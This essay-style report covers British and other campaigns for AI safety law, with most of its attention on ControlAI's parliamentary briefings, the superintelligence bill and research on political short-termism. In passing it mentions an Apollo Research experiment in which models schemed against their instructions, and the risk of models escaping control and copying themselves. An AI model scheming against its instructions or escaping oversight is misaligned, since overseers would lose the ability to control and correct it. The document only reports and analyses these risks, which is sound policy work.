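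The statement is cleverly worded. Its sentence on extinction reports what other people have said, so members can sign without taking a view on how likely extinction is. It also asks only for regulation, although ControlAI wants a ban. ControlAI argued for the ban more directly in later conversations, once members knew the subject better.

For members who want to do more, ControlAI advises on speeches, amendments and bills, and its *Campaign Statement* page has a complete draft bill that MPs and peers can introduce. García Martínez learned to mention such options early after a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do.

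### What members knew, and what persuaded them

García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had typically used ChatGPT for something simple, such as help with a speech. MPs had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had two to four, and some peers had none. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to research AI.

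These are a campaigner's impressions of people she was trying to persuade, but they fit what is known about staffing in Congress. The Oxford researchers who briefed parliamentarians in 2026 met a wider range of visitors.

Some members and staff doubted that AI could be dangerous. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something unacceptably risky, its board would step in. Others thought the problem was real but hopeless, since governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She replied that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology.

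She relied most on appeals to authority, because if she simply said that AI might cause extinction, members would ask how, and she would have to convince them by herself. She began with the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk and handed over the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members sometimes remarked on a name they knew, such as Bill Gates. When someone objected that chief executives exaggerate to attract investors, she pointed out that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions.

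A list of worried experts is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it leaves out experts who aren't worried, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off. A peer briefed on the subject only by ControlAI might not learn how much researchers disagree.

She also used lines that members could repeat to constituents. One was that AI is "grown, not built", a point Malo Bourgon had also made to the US Senate. Another was a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understood "maybe" 3% of how these systems work. She showed members an Apollo Research experiment in which models schemed against their instructions, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that their products are safe. She also cited a YouGov poll for ControlAI, which found that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems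 safe before release.

The comparison with bridges is a reasonable argument for safety standards but not for a ban, because governments license bridges and medicines once the test results are good enough. The case for a ban also depends on ControlAI's claim that nobody can build superintelligence safely in the foreseeable future.

### How many signed, and who is missing from the rate

By mid-May 2025 ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed its statement. By February 2026 it had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and had more than 100 supporters. MPs and staff who saw the statement at the start had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

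The later figures come from a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. Of the 125 signatories on 5 May, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and the share of people who signed after a meeting had reached about 48.5%.

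This rate covers only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. It leaves out two groups:

- Everyone who ignored the emails or declined to meet. A politician who gives up 45 minutes to hear about extinction is probably more open to the subject than one who doesn't, so the rate says little about how Parliament as a whole would respond.
- People who signed without a briefing, either by email or in person before the meeting had started. Leaving them out is fair, since no briefing persuaded them. There may be quite a few, because 48.5% of 160 meetings is only about 78 signatures.

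It is hard to say why the rate rose. Practice must have helped. García Martínez also says that once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, members began to introduce colleagues and signing looked less risky. AI was in the news more, especially after tools for making sexualised deepfakes spread. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, though lgonza and the co-author credit these with only five to ten signatures. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because García Martínez didn't say whom she had excluded from the earlier one.

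### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI beside eight other campaigns.

| Campaign | What it asked people to do | Backers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign the statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Back the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
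| People's Pledge | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Join a group with broad environmental principles | 80 now, more than 130 at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | About 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Sign a pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
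| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledge to be a "climate voter" | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |
| Results UK | Join parliamentary groups on international development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

According to one analysis, ControlAI had signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year, a pace only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask had matched. ControlAI had roughly three people working on Parliament, so this came to about 31 signatures per employee per year.

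The two writers have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The post ends by recommending donating to ControlAI.

Some of its findings are less certain than they appear. The 16-month period starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from then, ControlAI recruited about 75 people a year, still well ahead of Zero Hour's 45 but behind the People's Pledge. ControlAI's advantage per employee over Zero Hour is also doubtful, because Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament and so gained between 22 and 45 supporters for each of them. Councillors and voters are also a poor basis for judging a campaign aimed at parliamentarians.

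ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament, but the claim that it had none of the other campaigns' advantages is also too strong. García Martínez used a statement signed by some of the most famous people in AI, the governing party's existing promise of binding rules, and polls showing that the public wanted such rules.

The writers acknowledge that they can't separate the method's effect from the skill of the people using it, and that they don't know how many members would have come to the same view anyway. The second problem is serious because Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, had co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years. The writers also accept that signatures are not policy. A donor who wants to reduce extinction risk would need to know what the signatures led to, which the number gained per employee doesn't measure.

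### Whom ministers meet

Using official records, the same post counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the lead department, Science, Innovation and Technology, industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. The post puts the ratio there at 8.7 industry voices to each voice from outside industry.

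The exact ratio of industry to non-industry meetings is uncertain. The stated ratio matches 314 industry meetings out of 350, which leaves 36 for everyone else, but elsewhere the post gives 28 for all non-industry voices, which would make the ratio about 11 to one. Either way, ministers heard from companies far more often than from anyone else.

As lgonza and the co-author point out, the count doesn't compare ControlAI's access with the industry's on equal terms. Companies concentrate on ministers, who have to publish their meetings, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who don't have to, so nobody knows how many MPs a company such as Google met over the same period. García Martínez says several MPs and their staff told her that technology firms often lobbied them. The official figures also leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers. A minister responsible for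 attracting investment has ordinary reasons to meet companies, so 530 meetings alone are not evidence of undue influence.

### Two debates in the Lords

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI under control. He thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to proceedings republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He had first spoken about the subject in the Lords in his twenties.

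The briefings had clearly influenced what some peers said. Baroness Foster explained that modern AI is grown rather than built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's remark about understanding 3%, and Baroness Ritchie cited ControlAI's briefings when she said that no technical solution was in sight. In the second debate, Lord Clement-Jones repeated the 3% figure but left out Amodei's "maybe".

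Some peers focused on issues other than extinction risk. The Green peer Baroness Bennett thought there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and worried more about services that would fail in a power cut. Baroness Kidron, who supported ControlAI's statement, spent most of her time on Britain's dependence on American technology companies.

Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that it was best to regulate most AI where people use it, through existing regulators. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose systems a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Clement-Jones had identified the weakness in regulating use, because such a rule would miss a model that escapes before anyone uses it, just as a rule that begins at release would miss one that escapes before release.

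On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The speakers split about evenly, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can reach such agreements in difficult times. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided pause would leave the field to North Korea or al-Qaeda, who could hide AI work more easily than they could a nuclear programme.

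Markham's argument counts against Britain stopping alone, which Hunt had not proposed. Lord Tarassenko's objection was more awkward for Hunt. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Tarassenko had concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He suggested consulting on a law requiring companies to open their models to AISI for testing. Such a law would fill the gap in AISI's powers, and Parliament could pass it without waiting for other countries.

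Baroness Lloyd, the minister, would not speculate about legislation. Debates of this kind end without a vote, so peers could press ministers for answers but not commit them to anything. Ministers still treated the subject seriously. Narayan had written in December that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, and Parallel Parliament records Leong telling peers in February that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030.

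### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with help from ControlAI, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network, and the emergency would have to threaten very serious harm, such as widespread disruption to infrastructure or severe loss of life. The government would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

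ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* makes clear that the power would apply to data centres in Britain. Like a British law on testing, it would do little about a model running in the United States. But if a model escaped and copied itself to machines in Britain, the government would still be better off with the power to shut them down.

On 3 June the Commons had not yet considered the clause, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments. One, which would have required a strategy for relying less on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It is unclear whether Sobel's amendment was among the three.

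### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026 by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written a draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It had also presented a draft bill to 10 Downing Street.

The bill would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime punishable by large fines or prison. It would let the government monitor and restrict work that might lead to it, and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned.

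This definition describes what a system could do to the state and avoids any comparison with human intelligence, which would be difficult to measure. But nobody can safely test whether a finished system could overpower the authorities. In practice the ban would depend on rules for earlier stages of development, and it is hard to decide where those rules should begin. Starting early could cover ordinary research at companies such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but starting late may leave the authorities no time to act.

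The government had rejected the bill before Sobel spoke. Officials said it was not the "right approach", although they were exploring narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Without government support, the bill had almost no chance of passing. Sobel used the ten-minute rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech in the main chamber but no guaranteed time for a later debate. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his slot between a statement on online safety and the Health Bill. The next stage is the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles. Bills from the annual ballot of backbenchers have priority for this debate on a few Fridays a year. Other bills usually get through only if no MP present objects.

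Sobel's bill did not get a second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's calendar for that day lists 22 private members' bills, but not his. Thirteen of the 22 belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch.

A bill like this can still serve as publicity. Before introducing it, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it would force the government to face the threat, and that AI safety had to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham promised in November to make AI safety part of the presidency, though others had also asked him for a treaty.

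### Do signatures predict votes?

MPs' signatures are a weak guide to what Parliament will do. Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill had won the support of 192 MPs since 2020, about four times as many as have signed ControlAI's statement. When the bill came up on 11 July 2025, members shouted "Object" and the Commons put off the debate until the following May (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Some of the 192 may have left Parliament by then, but keeping them all would have made little difference, because a single objection is enough to postpone the debate.

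Friends of the Earth got the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act of 2008. Its campaign had signatures from 64% of MPs and letters from about 200,000 people, and the government adopted the idea as its own bill. The People's Pledge offers some evidence that MPs who sign a pledge tend to vote in line with it. Seven months after it began, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on the EU. But many of them had wanted one for years, so the pledge may only have recorded views they already held.

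The shutdown amendment is the best available test in ControlAI's case. Even if Sobel and all 11 co-sponsors had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. This comparison may be slightly unfair, as an amendment needs few sponsors and ControlAI may not have asked everyone.

The 125 signatories did not all want the same thing, so their signatures should not be counted as votes for Sobel's bill. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, is one of ControlAI's named supporters. Speaking for the Conservatives in the debate on 8 January, he asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, better international coordination and more work on alignment. He did not ask for a ban or for binding rules, although he had signed a statement calling for binding rules.

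Signatories can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's support is spread across the parties, so one party's defeat should reduce that support less.

### Similar briefings in Washington and Ottawa

In May and June 2023 Akash, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, which Akash and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. The center is the American non-profit behind the statement on extinction that ControlAI later used. Akash, too, started with cold emails and found people who were short of time and grateful for basic explanations. Few thought the idea of extinction was absurd. Most were glad that somebody was working on it but had no plans to do so themselves.

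About one office in ten was thinking of introducing or helping with legislation, and Akash found roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill. Many others asked to see a draft law, which Akash didn't have. ControlAI had one by the time it asked Sobel's colleagues for support in 2026. It had also mostly briefed politicians themselves, who can sign a statement or table an amendment immediately, whereas an American staffer has to persuade a boss first.

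Akash usually mentioned loss of control only as one of several dangers, and later regretted it. García Martínez's experience suggests that he could have been blunter, though she briefed British parliamentarians after two more years of news about AI.

The American politician Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator lgonza and the co-author could find who had signed the 2023 statement. Three years later, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. By then ControlAI was working in Washington too. With the equivalent of just over one full-time employee, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months.

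In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. According to lgonza and the co-author, this led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence and a new campaign to prohibit it. They mention the hearings only in passing and don't show that the briefings caused them. If the briefings did, ControlAI gave Canadian legislators a chance to question witnesses who disagree with each other, which a signature can't provide.

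## What research says about elections and neglect of the future

Most of the congressional staff whom Akash briefed in 2023 were content to leave extinction risk to others. People often attribute this kind of response to political short-termism, governments' preference for policies that bring benefits soon over those that bring larger benefits later. Research only partly supports the common view that elections are to blame. American voters seem to reward presidents for disaster relief but not for preventing disasters. However, politicians do not reliably avoid long-term policies when an election is near, and China, which has no competitive elections, has also been slow to pass an AI law.

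### Four explanations

Political scientists use the term "policy investment" for a policy that imposes costs now for the sake of larger benefits later. A law that makes companies pay for safety tests today, to prevent a catastrophe some years from now, is one example. Researchers give four main reasons why governments make too few of these investments:

- Voters are impatient, and value a benefit less simply because it comes later.
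- Voters doubt that the benefit will come at all. The policy might not work, or a later government might drop it and spend the money on something else.
- Politicians expect to be out of office by the time the benefit arrives, so somebody else will get the credit.
- Organised groups bear the costs now and lobby against the policy. The people who would benefit are scattered, and some of them are not yet born.

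In *Representing future generations*, a talk from the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, John adds several more explanations, including political polarisation and the human tendency to underrate unlikely disasters. It matters which explanation is right, because an expert can do very little about impatience but might be able to do something about doubt.

### The incentive in numbers

In this example with invented figures, a policy costs 100 now and prevents harm worth 1,000 in year ten. Terms last four years, and the incumbent has a 50% chance of winning each re-election. Voters blame the incumbent for the whole cost, but give whoever is in office then only 20% of the credit for the harm prevented.

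The incumbent has to win twice to be in office in year ten, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The expected credit is therefore 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 50. An incumbent who cares only about credit and blame will decline the policy, although the public would gain 900 from it.

| When the harm would come | Re-elections needed | Chance of still being in office | Expected credit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
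| Year three | None | 100% | 200 | Accept |
| Year seven | One | 50% | 100 | Could go either way |
| Year ten | Two | 25% | 50 | Decline |

The incumbent may lose office and gets too little credit, and fixing either problem would be enough for the incumbent to accept. Full credit raises the figure for year ten to 250, and a 75% chance of winning each election raises it to about 113.

Real politicians are not this selfish, and a party can claim credit after its leader has gone. But 20% may be too high, because voters don't see a disaster that was prevented. If they give no credit, the incumbent rejects the policy even when the harm would come in year three.

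### Voters reward relief, not preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tried to measure how much credit voters give for disaster spending. They compared federal spending with votes in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, which is money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, which is money spent beforehand, for example on flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national conditions in each election year, so that a county's usual politics would not distort the result.

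Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending won no votes that they could detect, even though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage over one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. An extra dollar of preparedness would probably have saved less than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first, but the spending gap is still very large.

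This study's own tests mostly count against the claim, which it is often cited to prove, that voters think only about the short term. Voters did not reward presidents even for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term, so the main problem can't be that a successor takes the credit. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not just remembering the latest payment.

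Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but ignored relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such spending.

This is discouraging for AI policy. A law on frontier AI would benefit everybody, but it would not pay money to individual voters. Voters could give politicians almost no credit for passing it, in which case it would not help much if the danger were to arrive sooner or if terms of office were longer.

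Other researchers think voters care more about prevention than this. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research on surveys and referendums that found support for prevention in both parties. It also mentions a 2023 survey that asked voters to divide $100 million between relief and preparedness. The median answer gave preparedness 48%, far more than its actual share of spending. Legislators typically assume the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

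Both sides could be right. A survey asks people specifically about prevention, whereas someone choosing a president also has the economy and many other issues to consider. Likewise, an MP can conclude from ControlAI's poll on safety before release that a safety law would be popular, but not that anyone would change their vote over one.

A disaster can make voters care about prevention, but the effect may not last. Experts had called California's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64% in favour, only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the two questions were not quite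 the same. The risk that concern will fade gives the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, good reason to act quickly.

Healy and Malhotra also found a hint that governments can make preparedness visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Compared with 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did slightly better in 2000 in the counties with these communities than elsewhere, though something else about the counties could explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, the same day an earthquake hit the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

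### Doubt rather than impatience

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested voters' reasons more directly. In an earlier conference paper, *Does Timing Matter?*, they had pointed out that decades of research on public opinion had almost completely ignored the timing of a policy's costs and benefits. For *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they ran a survey experiment in 2008 on a plan to reform Social Security, the American state pension system, with costs at the start and benefits later. Some people read that the benefits would arrive after five years, and others read that they would arrive after 40. Everyone then said whether they supported the plan and would be willing to pay for it.

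People liked the plan less when the benefits came later, but Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience was the reason. Much of the difference came from doubt about whether the plan would still work so far ahead and whether politicians would keep to it. Delay also reduced support more when the researchers described the benefits only in words than when they gave a dollar figure.

Supporters of AI safety laws can't easily supply such a figure, and they face more doubt than pension reformers do. Everybody accepts that people grow old and need an income, but the guests at the Senate's forum on catastrophic risk disagreed about whether there was a catastrophe to prevent.

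Still, this is fairly good news for people who brief legislators, because a briefing can change someone's mind about how likely a danger is, even if it won't make them more patient. Trust in whoever carries out the policy may help too. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argue in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that people support public investment when they expect the government to deliver what it promised. According to Ogami's (2024) research review, *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, Americans in their experiment were more willing to pay higher taxes for infrastructure if the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money.

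Ogami also describes a Finnish experiment by Christensen and Rapeli, in which people accepted policies that would bring benefits in five to ten years but were much less keen on waiting 20 to 30 years. Trust in parliament and politicians made no difference in this experiment. If voters elsewhere are similar, a warning about AI in the early 2030s should be more effective than one about the 2050s, and "long-term" is an unhelpful name for the risk.

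### Does an approaching election make things worse?

Ogami looked for studies of when democracies make policy investments and when they don't. A database search produced 341 papers, of which 28 met his criteria, and their citations led him to 29 more. The results are much less uniform than the usual story about elections suggests.

| Circumstance | Evidence that it discourages policy investment | Evidence that it doesn't, or that the effect depends on the policy |
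|---|---|---|
| An election is near | Ruling parties in 125 countries tended to produce fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election | Members of the US House were more likely to vote for environmental bills before an election. Canadian local politicians were no more reluctant to invest in infrastructure |
| The contest is close | Pension reforms in four countries suggest that governments invest when they feel safe | House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to vote for environmental bills at election time |
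| The government is cutting its budget | Rich countries cut infrastructure and research | They mostly protected education and childcare, which pay off sooner |
| Other spending has to fall | Europeans' support for education spending dropped if it meant cutting pensions or unemployment benefits | People who were satisfied with their government objected less |
| Companies bear the costs | Fossil fuel firms lobbied against climate laws | Firms that expected to gain, or expected their rivals to pay more, lobbied in favour |

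The finding about the US House is probably the most relevant to AI. Members who took a lot of money from the oil and gas industry tended to vote against environmental bills, but became more willing to vote for them as an election approached. So an election can help a long-term policy that the public supports and an industry opposes. AI safety laws seem to fit that description, though an election would help them only if voters notice how their representative voted.

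The row on companies also looks familiar. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which mostly required it to do things it was already doing.

This evidence has two limitations. Ogami reviews the studies without combining their effect sizes, so a survey of Swedish councillors can count for as much as data from 125 countries. Much of the research is also about climate change, and scientists agree far more about the danger of climate change than about the danger of superintelligence.

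Some political scientists doubt that democracy has a built-in bias against the future. Stoker argues in *The Myth of Democratic Myopia* that strong interest groups and clever politicians, among other things, can keep long-term policies going. Leruth suggests in *Political Long-Termism in Australia and the European Union* that the EU's unusual structure can shield long-term policies from some of the pressures on national governments. The EU has gone further on loss of control than Congress or the British Parliament, but the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations probably contributed at least as much to that as the EU's structure did.

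### The problem of speed

Even a government that cared enough about the future could act too late. Sucha (2025), in *Before AGI arrives*, warns that AI is improving exponentially while democratic institutions respond at "traditional policy speeds". He says governments have until about 2030 to catch up.

AISI gives models cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that limit was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the limit was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

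If the length doubles every eight months, it grows 8-fold over a two-year Congress, from 16 minutes to about two hours. If it doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold, to seven and a half hours. A member who drafts a bill in the first month with current models in mind could be voting on it when models are very different.

The rate seems reasonably solid up to early 2026. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results on software tasks from METR, the American group that tests advanced models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time for cyberattack skills of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

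Later models were too capable for the test to measure well. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could tell that both models were well ahead of the trend, but not whether a new, faster trend had begun. It had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, so its results understate what the models can do.

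The doubling times do not show how well a model would do against a real, defended network. AISI has since built a harder test, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weaknesses. Eight months earlier, the best model had just managed to break into a small, weakly defended one. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models an easier start than intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out.

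These figures also don't measure loss of control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the prime minister's warning about self-improving AI to the doubling times, but a model that is good at breaking into networks can't necessarily design its own successor. The companies' figures on automated research, in the letter to Burnham, are more relevant to self-improvement.

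Faster AI progress gives politicians more reason to act but less time to do it. If the danger moves from year ten to year three, it falls within the incumbent's own term, and the incumbent in the illustration accepts the policy. But the EU took about three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, so a law proposed today might pass at about the same time as the harm occurs.

### China has no competitive elections and no AI law

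If elections were the main cause of neglect, China should have acted well before the democracies. Its leaders do not face voters, and they can reasonably expect their party to still be in power in ten years.

China's leaders have also heard from experts. The Politburo, the Communist Party's group of top leaders, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. These sessions resemble closed briefings, in that an academic lectures the leaders in private and state media publish a summary. At both, Xi Jinping called for AI to be safe and controllable. The cabinet put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The most likely reason, and one that politicians in democracies often give too, is that China's leaders did not want to hold back companies trying to catch up with American ones.

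On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that the plans include safety standards for every stage of a system's life, and that Wang wanted companies to disclose safety risks and incidents. Companies would get transition periods. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

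China does have rules. The government counted nearly 200 key AI standards as of August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). China can also move very fast without a new law. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. It gave the public a month to comment, but made exporters register with the government immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for that in earlier revisions of the list.

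A ministry spokesperson said one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The rules may help with that, but they govern what Chinese companies export, not how safely those companies build models at home. China has also used the list for years to gain leverage over other countries.

China's record shows that a government can put off AI legislation without facing elections. But China differs from the democracies in many other ways, so its case alone can't settle how much elections matter. China, the EU, Britain and the US Congress all became more active in 2026, when models became much more capable and some of them broke into real systems. This timing suggests a cause that all these governments share.

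Fankhauser and colleagues, whose work Ogami reviews, studied a larger number of countries and found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years but still pass more on average than other countries. A country without elections avoids that dip, but it also has no opposition parties and few independent campaigners to demand a law.

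## AI policy through elections and budget rounds in Britain, the United States and Canada

By mid-2024 Britain, the United States and Canada had all made some progress towards binding rules for AI developers. Britain's new government had promised a law, Canada had a bill in committee, and an American presidential order was already in force. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order two weeks later. The British government has still not introduced its bill. Only the American reversal clearly resulted from an election. In Canada the same party stayed in power, and Britain's bill stalled under the government that had promised it.

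### Britain's promised bill

Before the July 2024 election, which it won with a large majority, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within two weeks, in the King's Speech, where a government announces its bills for the coming session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones (2026) recalls in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The speech included more than 35 bills, none on frontier AI. The investor Nathan Benaich thought AI labs would be "breathing a sigh of relief", according to Fast Company's *The new UK Prime Minister hints at how AI will be regulated*.

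Ministers had a narrow bill in mind. It would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. AISI can currently test a model only with the company's permission. The bill would also have given AISI a basis in law.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate on AI within a year. By March 2025 the expected date had slipped from the end of 2024 to summer 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), citing a Guardian report, linked the delay to the government's wish to align with the new Trump administration. Computing reported repeated delays over fear of an American backlash.

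Ministers did not give that reason when MPs asked. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 February 2025, the day US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. An MP asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting. Vallance answered that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions, with a consultation to follow. But the transcript, *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), also records him saying that it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with bespoke rules, which is more or less the argument for waiting to see what Washington does. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was suspicious enough to raise the question publicly, as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported.

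For a few weeks that spring, the planned law was mainly about long-term AI risk. Vallance told lawmakers on 29 April that it would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and leave out anything regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers would reserve the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected.

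The government then tied the AI bill to copyright. The House of Lords kept trying to amend a separate data bill to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they trained on, and the government kept refusing. In May Kyle offered to settle the dispute later with a "comprehensive" law (Hersey, 2025, *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says*). By June the government planned for the AI bill to cover both safety and copyright, which Tech Monitor reported would delay it by at least a year.

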